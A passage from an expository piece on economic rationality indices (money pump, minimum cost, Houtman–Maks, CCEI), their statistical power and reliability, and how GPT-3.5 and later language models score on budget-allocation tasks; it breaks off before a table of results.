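Most datasets that violate GARP contain several cycles, each with its own MPI. Echenique and colleagues summarise these MPIs by their mean or median, but either can get worse when a chooser becomes more consistent. In an example from Lanier and colleagues, put in terms of apples and pears, a chooser buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (40, 20) at prices (2, 1), then faces prices (2, 1) again and buys (33⅓, 33⅓). The four violation cycles have MPIs of 0.20, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07, with a mean of 0.125. If the last purchase is (33, 34) instead, the two mildest cycles disappear, but the mean rises to 0.167 and the median rises too.

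The maximum MPI stays at 0.20 throughout, but it can understate how much a trader could extract. Lanier and colleagues give another example, with four purchases, in which a trader could extract 4 from purchases 1 and 2, 5 from purchases 1 and 4, or 4 from purchases 3 and 4. The maximum reflects only the 5, but the trader could extract 8 by combining the two smaller cycles.

Lanier and colleagues propose using this total, which is the most a trader could extract overall without losing on any step. It can also be interpreted in terms of utility. If utility adds up across purchases, the total is the least the chooser could have saved while reaching the same overall utility and staying within each budget, under the utility function most favourable to the chooser. They know of no such result for the mean or the maximum. The total is also easy to compute by linear programming.

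The mean and median money pump indices are hard to compute. Echenique and colleagues had 26 periods of purchases per household, which allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they checked only the 95,225 cycles of two, three or four purchases. Smeulders and three co-authors proved in 2013 that computing the exact mean or median is NP-hard. They suggested using the maximum and minimum instead, because both have fast algorithms.

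The maximum MPI is much easier to compute than the mean. To find out whether any cycle has an MPI above 0.10, one can subtract 10% of the spending from the saving at each step and look for a cycle whose remainders add up to more than zero. Standard network algorithms do this quickly without listing the cycles, and repeating the search with other percentages narrows down the maximum. The mean depends on every cycle, so there is no such shortcut for it.

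Kader's method estimates the mean by sampling. It puts the purchases in a random order and turns every run of consecutive purchases into a cycle by linking the last purchase back to the first. It also treats every pair of non-consecutive purchases as a cycle. With 25 purchases, this gives 576 cycles. The method discards the cycles that do not violate GARP, then repeats with new random orders.

Such a sample overrepresents short cycles. With 25 purchases, every two-step cycle appears in every order, but a particular three-step cycle appears in only one in 200 orders. Kader corrects for this by giving each three-step cycle 200 times the weight of a two-step cycle, and longer cycles even more. The weighted average then converges on the true mean as the number of orders grows. A similar calculation gives the median. The method could fail on data whose only violations are very long cycles, because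 a random order would rarely contain one.

Kader tried it on the supermarket data of Echenique and colleagues, in which 396 of 494 households violated GARP. About 1,200 random orders were enough for most households. The estimated mean MPI averaged 6.07% across the 396 households, compared with 6.10% when only cycles of up to four purchases are counted, so the earlier shortcut of leaving out longer cycles had little effect. The minimum MPI averaged 3.4% and the maximum 9.4%, so the choice between minimum, mean and maximum matters far more here than the treatment of long cycles.

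Published MPIs are therefore hard to compare unless each paper states its version. PrefGraph's MPI is that of the costliest cycle. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the mean over two-step cycles only. With two goods, any dataset that violates GARP contains at least one two-step cycle, so this version never misses a violation, but its value can differ from the mean over all cycles. In the four-cycle example above, it is 0.15 rather than 0.125.

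### The minimum cost index

Mark Dean and Daniel Martin proposed another measure, published in 2016, that responds to both the number and the size of the violations. Their minimum cost index removes all cycles by ignoring some of the comparisons between bundles. Ignoring a comparison costs the amount the chooser would have saved by buying the other bundle. The index is the lowest total cost of removing all cycles, divided by total spending on all purchases, so 0 is the best score. In the running example, ignoring either of the two conflicting preferences costs 20, and the chooser spent 300 altogether, so the index is 20/300 = 0.067.

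Shiozawa (2015) proved in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* that this index is also NP-hard to compute, and Demuynck and Rehbeck give a mixed-integer program for computing it.

### Why the indices rank choosers differently

Each chooser in this table also bought (50, 50) at prices (1, 1), which is not part of any cycle.

| Bought at (1, 2) | Bought at (2, 1) | CCEI | HMI | MPI | Minimum cost index |
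|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 40) | (40, 20) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| (20, 40) | (34, 32) | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| (30, 35) | (35, 30) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| (20, 40) | (33⅓, 33⅓) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 |

The CCEI and the minimum cost index rank the chooser who bought (34, 32) as more rational than the one who bought (35, 30), because ignoring a missed saving of 2 is enough to break the first chooser's cycle. The MPI also counts the first chooser's missed saving of 20 on the other step, so it reverses the ranking, since the second chooser passed up only 5 on each step. The HMI scores them equally. In the bottom row, one step is an exact tie, so the cycle can be broken without ignoring any saving, and neither the minimum cost index nor the CCEI detects the violation.

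Adding consistent purchases also changes some of the indices but not others. If the chooser in the top row makes 22 more purchases of 100 each, and these create no new cycles, the CCEI stays at 0.80 and the MPI at 0.20, but the HMI rises to 0.96 and the minimum cost index falls to 0.008. If the 25 purchases instead contained ten separate pairs as inconsistent as the one in the top row, and no other cycles, the CCEI and the mean MPI would still be 0.80 and 0.20, but the HMI would be 0.60 and the minimum cost index 0.08. The HMI is therefore useful alongside the CCEI in experiments on language models. A model that misreads one prompt out of 25 could get a CCEI of 0.50, and an HMI of 0.96 would show that the low score came from a single answer.

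The HMI can also be less sensitive to the range of prices. The chooser from the discussion of the CCEI, who spends everything on whichever fruit is more expensive, has an MPI of 0.50 at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) but only 0.09 at prices (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1). Its HMI is 1/2 in both cases. Like the CCEI, the other three indices give a perfect score to a chooser whose tastes happen to change with the prices.

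## When is a high score more than luck?

A chooser with no preferences can get a perfect score if the budgets give it few chances to contradict itself. For example, suppose a chooser splits its money between apples and pears at random, with every split equally likely. It faces two budgets from the running example, each with 100 to spend, at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1).

If the random chooser spends a share s of its budget of 100 on apples at prices (1, 2), it gets 100s apples and 50(1 − s) pears. That bundle would cost 50 + 150s at prices (2, 1), which is within the budget only if s is at most one third. Likewise, the bundle it buys at prices (2, 1) is affordable at prices (1, 2) only if it spent at least two thirds of its money on apples. A violation requires both, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. So the random chooser passes 89% of the time, and its average CCEI is 0.98.

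The power of a test is the probability that it catches a chooser like this one, here 11%. Adding the third budget from the running example, at prices (1, 1), wouldn't help, because its line lies beyond the other two and meets them only at the corners. Repeating the purchases at (1, 2) and (2, 1) does help, since one bad purchase at each set of prices is then enough for a violation:

| Purchases at each set of prices | Random chooser satisfies GARP | Random chooser has a CCEI of at least 0.95 |
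|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 3 | 50% | 57% |
| 6 | 17% | 22% |
| 12 | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Moving the prices closer together also raises the power. With one purchase at prices (1, 1.1) and one at (1.1, 1), the power is 23%. But any violations are small. No chooser can score below 0.91 on that pair of budgets, and a random chooser scores at least 0.95 on 95% of attempts.

### Random choosers as a benchmark

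Gary Becker suggested in 1962 that economists could model irrational consumers as picking points on their budget lines at random. In 1987, Stephen Bronars turned this into a check on revealed-preference tests. The researcher simulates many random choosers on the experiment's budgets and reports the share that violate GARP.

Many experiments, including the one on GPT-3.5, now run this kind of check. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* used 25,000 simulated choosers, whose average CCEI was only 0.60. A score of 0.95 is therefore unlikely to be luck on that paper's budgets, though luck would usually produce one on the two budgets above.

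But people who choose inconsistently do not spread their choices evenly along the budget line. Suppose a chooser picks at random but always spends between 40% and 60% of its money on each fruit. It can never violate GARP at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), however many purchases it makes, so the test has no power against this chooser. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller used a more realistic benchmark, in which each simulated chooser draws from the choices that real subjects made on the same budget.

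A task that detects nearly every random chooser may still miss subtler departures from rationality. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) simulated consumers of four goods whose demand came from an ordinary utility function plus a distortion that no utility function could produce. They then estimated how many purchases a GARP test needs to detect such a consumer 90% of the time. Halving the distortion raised that estimate by about 37%.

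A task can also be so demanding that everyone fails. In the experiment behind *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, no subject satisfied GARP. The median subject had a CCEI of about 0.96 and 59 violations, compared with about 4,570 violations for simulated random choosers. On such a task, only the size of the failure distinguishes people from random choosers.

### Predictive success

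When data satisfy GARP, it is hard to know whether the theory has done well or the test was too easy. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, address this with predictive success, a measure Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. It equals 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, minus the share of all possible choices that would have passed, so it lies between −1 and 1.

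On the two budgets above, a chooser that passes gets 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, and one that fails gets −0.89. With 12 purchases at each set of prices, a pass gets 0.985 and a failure gets −0.015. A random chooser averages zero in both cases, because the less likely result has a score further from zero. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it could radically change economists' view of how well the theory performs.

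Predictive success counts a near miss as a failure. Mark Dean and Daniel Martin gave near misses partial credit by subtracting the average CCEI of random choosers from the actual chooser's CCEI. A perfect score is 0.02 above the random average on the two budgets and 0.40 above it on the physician study's budgets.

### Shuffling a chooser's own choices

In 2023 Laurens Cherchye and co-authors published a test that compares a chooser's data with scrambled versions of the same data. It keeps the budgets the same but randomly reassigns the shares of money that the chooser spent on each good to those budgets. If the chooser was responding consistently to prices, the scrambled data should score worse. At the usual 5% level, the chooser counts as an approximate utility maximiser if at most 5% of the scrambled datasets have a CCEI at least as high as that of the real data.

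Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, reports a proof that a random chooser gets this label no more than 5% of the time, and that with enough purchases the test almost always recognises an approximate maximiser. Seror applied a variant to 39 language models, replacing the shuffling with random picks from the options on offer. Several models picked "Option 1" in every round, which amounted to choosing at random because the options came in random order.

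The chooser in the running example spent 20% of its money on apples at prices (1, 2), 80% at (2, 1) and 50% at (1, 1). Of the six ways to assign these shares to the budgets, only the actual one produces a violation, so the chooser did worse than every other assignment of its own choices. But no chooser could pass this test with three purchases, because at least one of the six assignments, the actual one, always scores as well as the chooser did.

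The chooser that always spends between 40% and 60% on each fruit fails this test because every reshuffling also scores 1. A chooser that always spends exactly half on each also fails, even though its rule maximises a valid utility function (the number of apples times the number of pears), so failing the test does not prove that choices are random.

Whether a high score looks like more than luck can depend on the choice of benchmark. Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated two CCEI scores for each of 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. One came from an experiment with 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, when chance would decide which account paid out. The other came from two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, and both were well above the scores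 of uniformly random choosers. But 77% of the customers passed the shuffling test in the experiment, and only 23% did in the supermarket.

One likely reason is that uniformly random choosers have months with almost no meat or almost no vegetables, while few regular customers have such months. The shuffled data keep each customer's usual mix, and most customers' actual purchases were not clearly more consistent than their shuffled ones.

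### The 0.95 threshold

Researchers often count a CCEI of 0.95 or more as close enough to rational. Varian suggested this threshold as a matter of judgement. Unlike the 5% significance level in statistics, it does not hold the share of random choosers who pass below a fixed percentage. In the table above, that share falls from 91% to under 3% as the number of purchases grows.

A researcher who wants a cut-off with a known error rate has to calculate it for the budgets used in the test. With 12 purchases at each of the two sets of prices, about 5% of random choosers score above 0.90, so 0.90 would be an adequate cut-off. With one purchase at each, no cut-off would work, because 89% of random choosers get a perfect score.

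The cut-off also greatly affects how many people count as rational. In *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), subjects divided money among three assets on 50 budgets. Only 16.1% had a perfect score, but 63.1% scored above 0.95.

### More budgets, more goods

David Ahn and co-authors published an experiment of the same size in 2014, with three goods and 50 budgets. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report in *GARP-EFM* that only 20 of the experiment's 154 subjects satisfied GARP and that the average CCEI was 0.870. The supermarket customers averaged 0.941, but on only 22 budgets. Fifty purchases form 1,225 pairs that might conflict, while 22 form 231, so the lower average does not show that Ahn's subjects were less rational.

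Adding purchases to a dataset can never raise its CCEI, because every violation cycle in the shorter dataset is also in the longer one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the average CCEI was 0.967 for the first 11 decisions and 0.981 for the last 11, but only 0.941 for all 22 together.

More goods tend to make the test easier to pass. Suppose half the goods cost 1 and the other half cost 2, and then the two halves swap prices. A chooser violates GARP if it spends at least two thirds of its money on the more expensive half both times. With two goods, which is the example at the start of the section, a random chooser does this one time in nine. With more goods, a random chooser usually splits its money almost evenly between the halves, so the chance of a violation falls to one in 15 with four goods, one in 48 with ten and one in 238 with twenty.

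Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that this happens quite generally. Hold the number of purchases fixed and divide all prices by income. Suppose that as goods are added, the ratios between prices on different occasions stay within fixed limits and continue to vary across goods. Then, for a large enough number of goods K, the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP is at least

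1 − C·e^(−cK),

where C is the number of possible cycles among the purchases and c is a positive constant that depends on the prices. As K grows, this share approaches 1 exponentially fast.

For each step of a cycle, from purchase t to purchase s, their proof uses the ratio of each good's price at t to its price at s. The cost of bundle s at the prices of t, as a fraction of the budget, is the average of these ratios, weighted by the share of spending on each good at s. Around a whole cycle, the ratios for any one good multiply to 1, so the unweighted average must be above 1 on at least one step. (In the example with two halves, it is 1.25 on both.) For that step to be a revealed preference, the chooser must have tilted its spending towards goods with low ratios by enough to bring the weighted average down to 1. When a random chooser divides its money among many goods, a tilt that large is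 extremely rare.

The theorem is about large numbers of goods, and adding a single good does not always weaken the test. If plums cost the same on both occasions, adding them to the apples and pears leaves the chance of a violation at one in nine. But in Crawford and Tian's simulations, with prices as spread out as in grocery data from Denver, the test was already weak at moderate numbers of goods. With 10 purchases, more than 90% of random choosers passed once there were 9 goods. With 20 purchases, it took 13 goods to reach that pass rate. A standard experimental design with 25 budgets caught more random choosers, but 60% still passed at 20 goods.

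A stricter theory can restore some of the test's power. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, almost every random chooser satisfies GARP, but only about 7% also satisfy it within each of six groups of four goods.

Three goods are too few to cause this problem. Dembo and colleagues found that their three-good budgets gave a stronger test than two-good budgets, especially of expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk. None of their subjects violated GARP only through longer cycles like the one with plums, so two-good tasks may not miss much, at least for people.

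### Is consistency a stable trait?

Some economists use the CCEI to measure how good a person's decisions are in general, and relate it to wealth and education. That makes sense only if a person who scores high once also scores high the next time.

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested how reliable individual rationality scores are by asking people to divide hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. Participants did the task twice in each of three formats (a diagram, a slider and a list of bundles). The researchers computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. They counted a value below 0.5 as poor and only 0.75 or more as good.

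| Comparison | CCEI | HMI |
|---|---|---|
| Same format twice in one session (148 people, 40 decisions each time) | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Different formats in the same session | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Diagram format, five months apart (97 people) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Published datasets from other experiments | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.69 |

Ahn and co-authors' data were among the published datasets, with a value of 0.41 for the CCEI. None of the values reached 0.75.

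Careless mistakes do not seem to be the main cause of the low reliability, because letting people revise some of their choices did not improve it. Nitsch and colleagues tentatively attribute it to a lack of variation between people. Most participants scored high, so even small fluctuations were enough to reorder them. The average score of the whole group predicted a person's next score better than that person's own previous score did. Any ranking of choosers that all score close to 1 has this problem, including a ranking of language models.

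The CCEI may also be unstable because it depends on the single worst cycle. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* reports a correlation between two blocks of choices of −0.03 for the CCEI and 0.02 for the money pump index, even though scores varied enough between people for a correlation to show. The correlation was 0.30 for the HMI and 0.35 for the minimum cost index, which are less sensitive to one extreme violation.

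Scores also carry over poorly from one setting to another. Among Chen and colleagues' 1,055 customers, consistency in the experiment was uncorrelated with consistency in the supermarket on all four indices. Even within the supermarket, correlations between scores in two food categories ranged from −0.05 to 0.17, and correlations between scores in two years ranged from 0.11 to 0.19.

The correlations were higher between experimental tasks. Another 302 customers divided tokens between two risky accounts, tokens between themselves and a stranger, and money between ham and tomatoes. The correlation was 0.41 between the risk and social tasks, 0.31 between the risk and food tasks, and 0.25 between the social and food tasks.

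Part of this may come from habits people apply to similar-looking screens. Some participants in the risky task consistently chose options near the middle when the two prices were close. Of these, 45% did the same in the social task, compared with 20% of the others. Chen and colleagues think the use of one rule of thumb in both tasks is a more likely explanation than a link between people's attitudes to risk and their generosity.

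## How did GPT-3.5 score on budget tasks?

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT in early 2023, was the first language model to be given budget tests. Its choices were more consistent than those of 347 Americans when the prompt stated prices in one way, and much less consistent when it stated the same prices in another. The economists Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong first compared the model with scores from earlier studies of people, in a May 2023 draft of their paper. They gave the same tasks to the Americans in July and published both sets of results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December.

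### The prompts

GPT-3.5-Turbo accepts three kinds of message. A system message sets the model's general behaviour, user messages contain the questions, and assistant messages normally hold the model's own earlier replies. Chen and colleagues used the system message to tell the model to act as a human decision maker, an assistant message to give it the rules of the task as background, and a user message to ask for each decision.

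The researchers also used the system message to require an answer in every round and to state that a missing answer would count as a random choice. Without this, the model might have replied that an AI language model cannot make decisions. It sometimes refused anyway, and the researchers left those replies out.

In each decision the model divided 100 points between two goods. There were four versions of the task, which economists call domains:

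- risk: two assets, with an even chance that either one would be the one to pay out
- time: dollars today and a check to cash in one month
- social: dollars for the decision maker and dollars for an anonymous stranger
- food: kilograms of ham and kilograms of tomatoes

The prompts stated returns rather than prices. A typical question might offer 0.8 dollars for every point invested in asset A and 0.2 dollars for every point in asset B. The price is the inverse of the return, so here a dollar from asset A costs 1.25 points and a dollar from asset B costs 5. A program drew the returns at random between 0.1 and 1, with at least one return set to 0.5 or higher, so a dollar from one asset could cost up to ten times as much as a dollar from the other.

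Chen and colleagues did 100 runs of 25 decisions in each domain, for a total of 10,000 decisions, all at temperature 0. Replies hardly vary at that temperature, so the runs presumably differed mainly in their prices. This makes them more like repeated tests of one chooser than a sample of 100 different choosers.

To test comprehension of the task, the researchers asked the model three questions in each domain, 25 times each. One was whether somebody who puts 90 points into asset A at a return of 0.8 has a chance of getting 72 dollars. They report no misunderstandings, but some questions also required a choice and a reason, and the sample replies to these raise doubts about comprehension. In one, the model spent 70 points on meat and 30 on tomatoes "because meat is more expensive", when a point bought four times as much meat as tomato. The checks suggest that the model could multiply points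 by returns, but they don't establish that it could identify the cheaper good.

The model may also have seen its own earlier choices. Chen and colleagues write in their appendix that they sent the 25 questions "continuously, without interruption", but they don't say whether each prompt included the previous answers. If each prompt did include them, the model could have stayed consistent by copying the pattern of its last few replies.

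### Scores against people and chance

The human participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and were representative of the US population. Each made 25 decisions in every domain, with the same wording used for GPT-3.5, and the median participant took about half an hour. Each earned $6, and one in 30 also received a bonus. In every domain but food, the bonus depended on one of that person's decisions.

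The researchers split the 347 human participants between three versions of the task. Judging by the sample sizes in the regressions, 115 people did the standard version, and these are the people in the table. Their GARP pass rates can be calculated from the predictive success scores in the appendix. A summary on the website of HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Zhong is a professor, wrongly says that all 347 faced the same choices as the model.

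| Domain | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people | GPT-3.5 runs that satisfy GARP | People who satisfy GARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79% |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43% |

GPT-3.5's lead over people looks large in pass rates but small in CCEI because most failures were mild. The averages imply a mean CCEI of about 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the domain, for people who violated GARP, and roughly 0.96 to 0.99 for the model's failed runs.

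GPT-3.5 and people both scored too high for luck to explain. On budgets drawn in the same way, 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Chen and colleagues found that CCEI scores exceeded the random choosers' average by 0.27 to 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and by 0.24 to 0.27 for people, so the random choosers must have averaged about 0.72.

GPT-3.5 also did better than people in every domain on the other three indices (Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost), and each difference was statistically significant. The researchers plot the distributions of these scores but give no averages, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are.

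The May draft compared GPT-3.5's CCEI with the average from earlier human studies, which was 0.918, with individual study averages ranging from 0.81 to 0.99. That comparison was weak because those studies used different budgets and numbers of decisions. Compared with people who faced the same kind of budgets, the model's lead fell from about 0.08 to between 0.012 and 0.036.

A calculation in the appendix helps show whether the model was copying its earlier answers. Chen and colleagues made 10,000 artificial choosers, each with 25 decisions drawn at random from different runs. If each run had settled on its own pattern, these mixtures would often violate GARP. When the decisions came from different people, whose tastes differ, at least 95% of the mixtures violated it in every domain. For GPT-3.5, 8% of the mixtures violated GARP in the risk domain, 26% in time, 26% in social and 9% in food,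 compared with 5%, 11%, 19% and 8% of the actual runs. So decisions from different runs were nearly as consistent with each other as decisions from the same run, except in the time domain, and most of the consistency must come from something that all the runs shared.

### One rule for four kinds of choice

A chooser can satisfy GARP while largely ignoring prices, for instance by spending everything on ham every time. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested for downward-sloping demand, which means buying relatively less of a good when its relative price rises. For each run, they calculated the rank correlation between ln(x_A/x_B) and ln(p_A/p_B), the logarithms of the quantity and price ratios. The correlation is −1 if a higher relative price always goes with a lower relative quantity, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The logarithm is undefined when either quantity is zero, so in those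 cases they shifted the choice by 0.1% of the budget.

The average correlations for GPT-3.5 ranged from −0.951 in the social domain to −0.992 in food. For people, they ranged from −0.673 in food to −0.826 in risk. The researchers conclude that the model responds to prices more sensibly than people do.

A chooser that ignores prices can also pass this check. If it puts 50 points on each good every time, it gets a correlation of exactly −1, because 50 points buy less of a good as its price goes up. It also satisfies GARP. Ruling this chooser out requires looking at how the model divided its points, which the researchers' estimates of the model's preferences make possible.

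They assumed that utility has a standard form with two parameters, known as constant elasticity of substitution:

U(x₁, x₂) = [α x₁^ρ + (1 − α) x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight α measures how much the chooser cares about the first good, such as its own money or meat. In the risk domain it is instead the weight on the better outcome. The curvature ρ measures how readily the chooser gives up one good for the other. At ρ = 1 it spends everything on whichever good offers more utility per point, at ρ close to 0 it spends a fixed share on each good, and at very negative values it keeps the quantities in a fixed proportion whatever the prices. Runs and people with a CCEI below 0.95 were too inconsistent for this exercise, so the researchers dropped them. Pooling all the remaining decisions gives these estimates:

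| Domain | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

Chen and colleagues interpret these numbers as preferences. They describe GPT-3.5 as closer to an expected-utility maximiser than people are (such a maximiser would have an α of 0.5 in the risk domain). They also describe it as more patient and more generous to strangers than people, with a weaker preference for meat.

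But the model's estimates are almost the same in all four domains, with both parameters close to one half. It is worth working out what such a chooser does. For this utility function, the share of the budget that goes to the first good is

g / [(p₁/p₂)^r + g], where r = ρ/(1 − ρ) and g = [α/(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − ρ)).

If α and ρ are both one half, then r and g are both 1, and the share is p₂/(p₁ + p₂). Write M and N for the returns that the prompt states for the two goods. Prices are 1/M and 1/N, so the share becomes

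M/(M + N).

The chooser divides its points in proportion to the returns in the prompt. If the returns are 0.8 and 0.2, it puts 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. The model's sample replies to the comprehension questions come close to this. At those returns, it allocated 75 and 25 points in the time domain, 80 and 20 in the social domain, and 70 and 30 in the food domain.

This rule satisfies GARP because it maximises √x₁ + √x₂. At prices (1, 2), for example, it gives 66⅔ apples and 16⅔ pears. Following it requires almost no thought about the goods. The simplest explanation of the estimates is that GPT-3.5 applied roughly the same arithmetic to choices involving assets, delayed payments, strangers and ham, and I see little reason to describe the result as patience or generosity.

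GPT-3.5's estimates of α and ρ hardly varied between runs. The standard deviation of α was 0.005 to 0.024 for GPT-3.5, depending on the domain, and 0.10 to 0.24 for people. The standard deviation of ρ was at most 0.072 for GPT-3.5, while for people it was 0.295 in the time domain and more than 3 in the others. Some of the human spread in ρ comes from a few people with extremely negative values, but the difference in α is large too.

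### Temperature and demographic labels

When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature, the model more often failed to give a usable answer, 4.7% of the time at 0.5 and 9.8% at 1. Among the valid answers, the CCEI and the demand correlations barely changed. If excluding unusable answers leaves a run with fewer decisions, it can raise the CCEI but not lower it, though this seems unlikely to account for scores so close to 1. The average preference estimates also stayed the same. Only the spread of ρ between runs grew, for example from 0.072 to 0.128 in the risk domain at a temperature of 0.5.

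They then added a description of the decision maker to the prompt. In different versions, the decision maker was male or female, a child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or African American or Asian. None of these labels had a significant effect on consistency, demand or estimated preferences. In the risk domain, for instance, the pooled α was 0.510 for both the child and the elderly person.

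The researchers find this somewhat reassuring about fairness, because the quality of the model's decisions did not depend on who it was asked to act as. But the same result makes GPT-3.5 a poor stand-in for a varied population. It divided its points the same way when asked to act as a child as when asked to act as a college graduate. Among the human participants, members of racial minorities had a CCEI 0.031 lower than white participants on average, other characteristics being equal, and people with no more than a high school education made measurably different choices about risk.

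### Rewording the prices

The standard prompts stated prices as "1 point = X units". In a second version, Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, so 0.8 dollars per point became 1.25 points per dollar. The budget sets were the same apart from rounding. In a third version, they kept the budget lines but listed 11 bundles from each and asked for the best one.

| Domain | CCEI, reworded prices | Runs below 0.9 | Demand correlation | CCEI, 11 options | Runs below 0.9 | Demand correlation |
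|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.901 | 34% | −0.053 | 0.843 | 51% | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.698 | 88% | 0.267 | 0.871 | 33% | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.894 | 49% | −0.449 | 0.780 | 55% | −0.533 |

Both changes lowered people's scores less than GPT-3.5's. Averaged over the four domains, people's CCEI fell by 0.027 with reworded prices and by 0.009 with listed options, while GPT-3.5's fell by about 0.15 in both cases. These drops reversed the ranking, and with reworded prices people averaged about 0.95 and the model about 0.84.

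GPT-3.5 scored worst in the social domain. Its mean CCEI there was 0.698, slightly below the average of about 0.72 for random choosers on the standard budgets. The correlation was also positive, so the model tended to buy relatively more of whichever good was more expensive. The chooser in the running example made the same mistake with apples and pears.

GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar and 10 points at 5 points per dollar would return 72 and 2 dollars. But when it had to choose an allocation at prices worded this way, its sample replies differed from those under the standard wording, and in different directions. In the time domain, it put 75 points on today under the standard wording, for 60 dollars now and 5 later, but only 40 on today and 60 on next month under the new wording, for 32 dollars now and 12 later. In the social domain, its allocation to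 itself rose from 80 points to all 100.

A steady misreading of the prices cannot fully explain GPT-3.5's results under the new prompt. Suppose the model divided its points in proportion to the costs in that prompt, as it had with the returns in the old one. At prices of 1.25 and 5, it would put 20 points on the first good and 80 on the second, and get 16 units of each. This mistake leads to equal quantities at any prices, which would fit correlations near zero. But it would also produce a perfect CCEI, because a chooser that always buys equal quantities maximises the smaller of the two, and GPT-3.5's CCEI was not perfect.

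Switching between the two rules would lower the score. For example, a chooser might misread prices of (1, 2.5) and buy 28.6 units of each good, then read prices of (1.25, 2) correctly and buy (49.2, 19.2). The second bundle would have cost 97 at the first prices, and the first would have cost 93 at the second. The two purchases contradict each other and the CCEI is 0.97, even though following either rule consistently would have given a score of 1. Scores as low as 0.70 require larger errors, but probably of a similar kind, where the model treats some prices one way and some another.

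In a 2025 summary of the study, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's sensitivity to wording may come from existing biases, too little training on the less common formats, or habits that language models tend to have when a task is unfamiliar. Such habits might include splitting the points evenly or picking an extreme option.

Even splits do not explain much of the drop with reworded prices. The demand plots are flatter there than in the standard version, as one would expect if the model often divided its points evenly, but a model that always did so would have a CCEI of 1 and a correlation of −1. Even splits could therefore contribute to the drop only if the model alternated them with other allocations.

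Extreme options explain the third version better. When the model chose from a list of 11 options, the demand plots show many more decisions to take only one of the goods. This is not inconsistent in itself either, since a chooser that always buys only the cheaper good scores 1, and so does one that always buys only ham. But extreme choices make each mistake lower the score more. In the running example, spending everything on the more expensive fruit lowers the CCEI from 0.80 to 0.50. This may be why the scores with listed options were so low even though the model usually leaned towards the cheaper good, as the correlations of about −0.5 show.

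The list itself was not much of an obstacle, since people's average score barely changed when they chose from options spaced the same way. The options were 10 points apart, so even a rational chooser could appear slightly inconsistent if its favourite bundle fell between two of them.

GPT-3.5's replies to the comprehension questions are also hard to reconcile with a preference for extremes. When it had 11 options, the model often chose one with no balance at all. The comprehension questions offered only two, (40, 10) and (72, 2), in the time, social and food domains. The first is the result of splitting 100 points evenly at returns of 0.8 and 0.2. GPT-3.5 chose it in all three sample replies and gave balance as the reason in the social and food domains.

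The choices in both altered versions were too inconsistent to fit a well-behaved utility function, so Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences for either.

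## What do later models score, and what changes their scores?

By 2025, the strongest language models made almost perfectly consistent choices on the kind of budget task given to GPT-3.5 two years earlier. Smaller models' scores ranged from 0.99 down to roughly the level of random choice, depending on how researchers asked the questions.

The best evidence comes from *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025). They tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong, two of the paper's coauthors, had also worked on the GPT-3.5 experiment.

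### Four models on the same tasks

Each model did 100 runs of 25 decisions about risk and 100 runs of 25 decisions about sharing with a stranger. As before, it divided 100 points between two accounts with different returns in each decision. The prompt contained a hypothetical payment rule, a worked example and comprehension questions. Wang and colleagues used each model's default temperature, which ranged from 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1 for GPT-4o. They asked for one decision at a time and included the whole conversation so far in each new prompt.

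They then changed the format in two ways. In one version, a single prompt contained all 25 tasks and the model answered them together. In the other, the model picked from 21 listed allocations, 5 points apart, instead of naming its own. These are the mean CCEIs:

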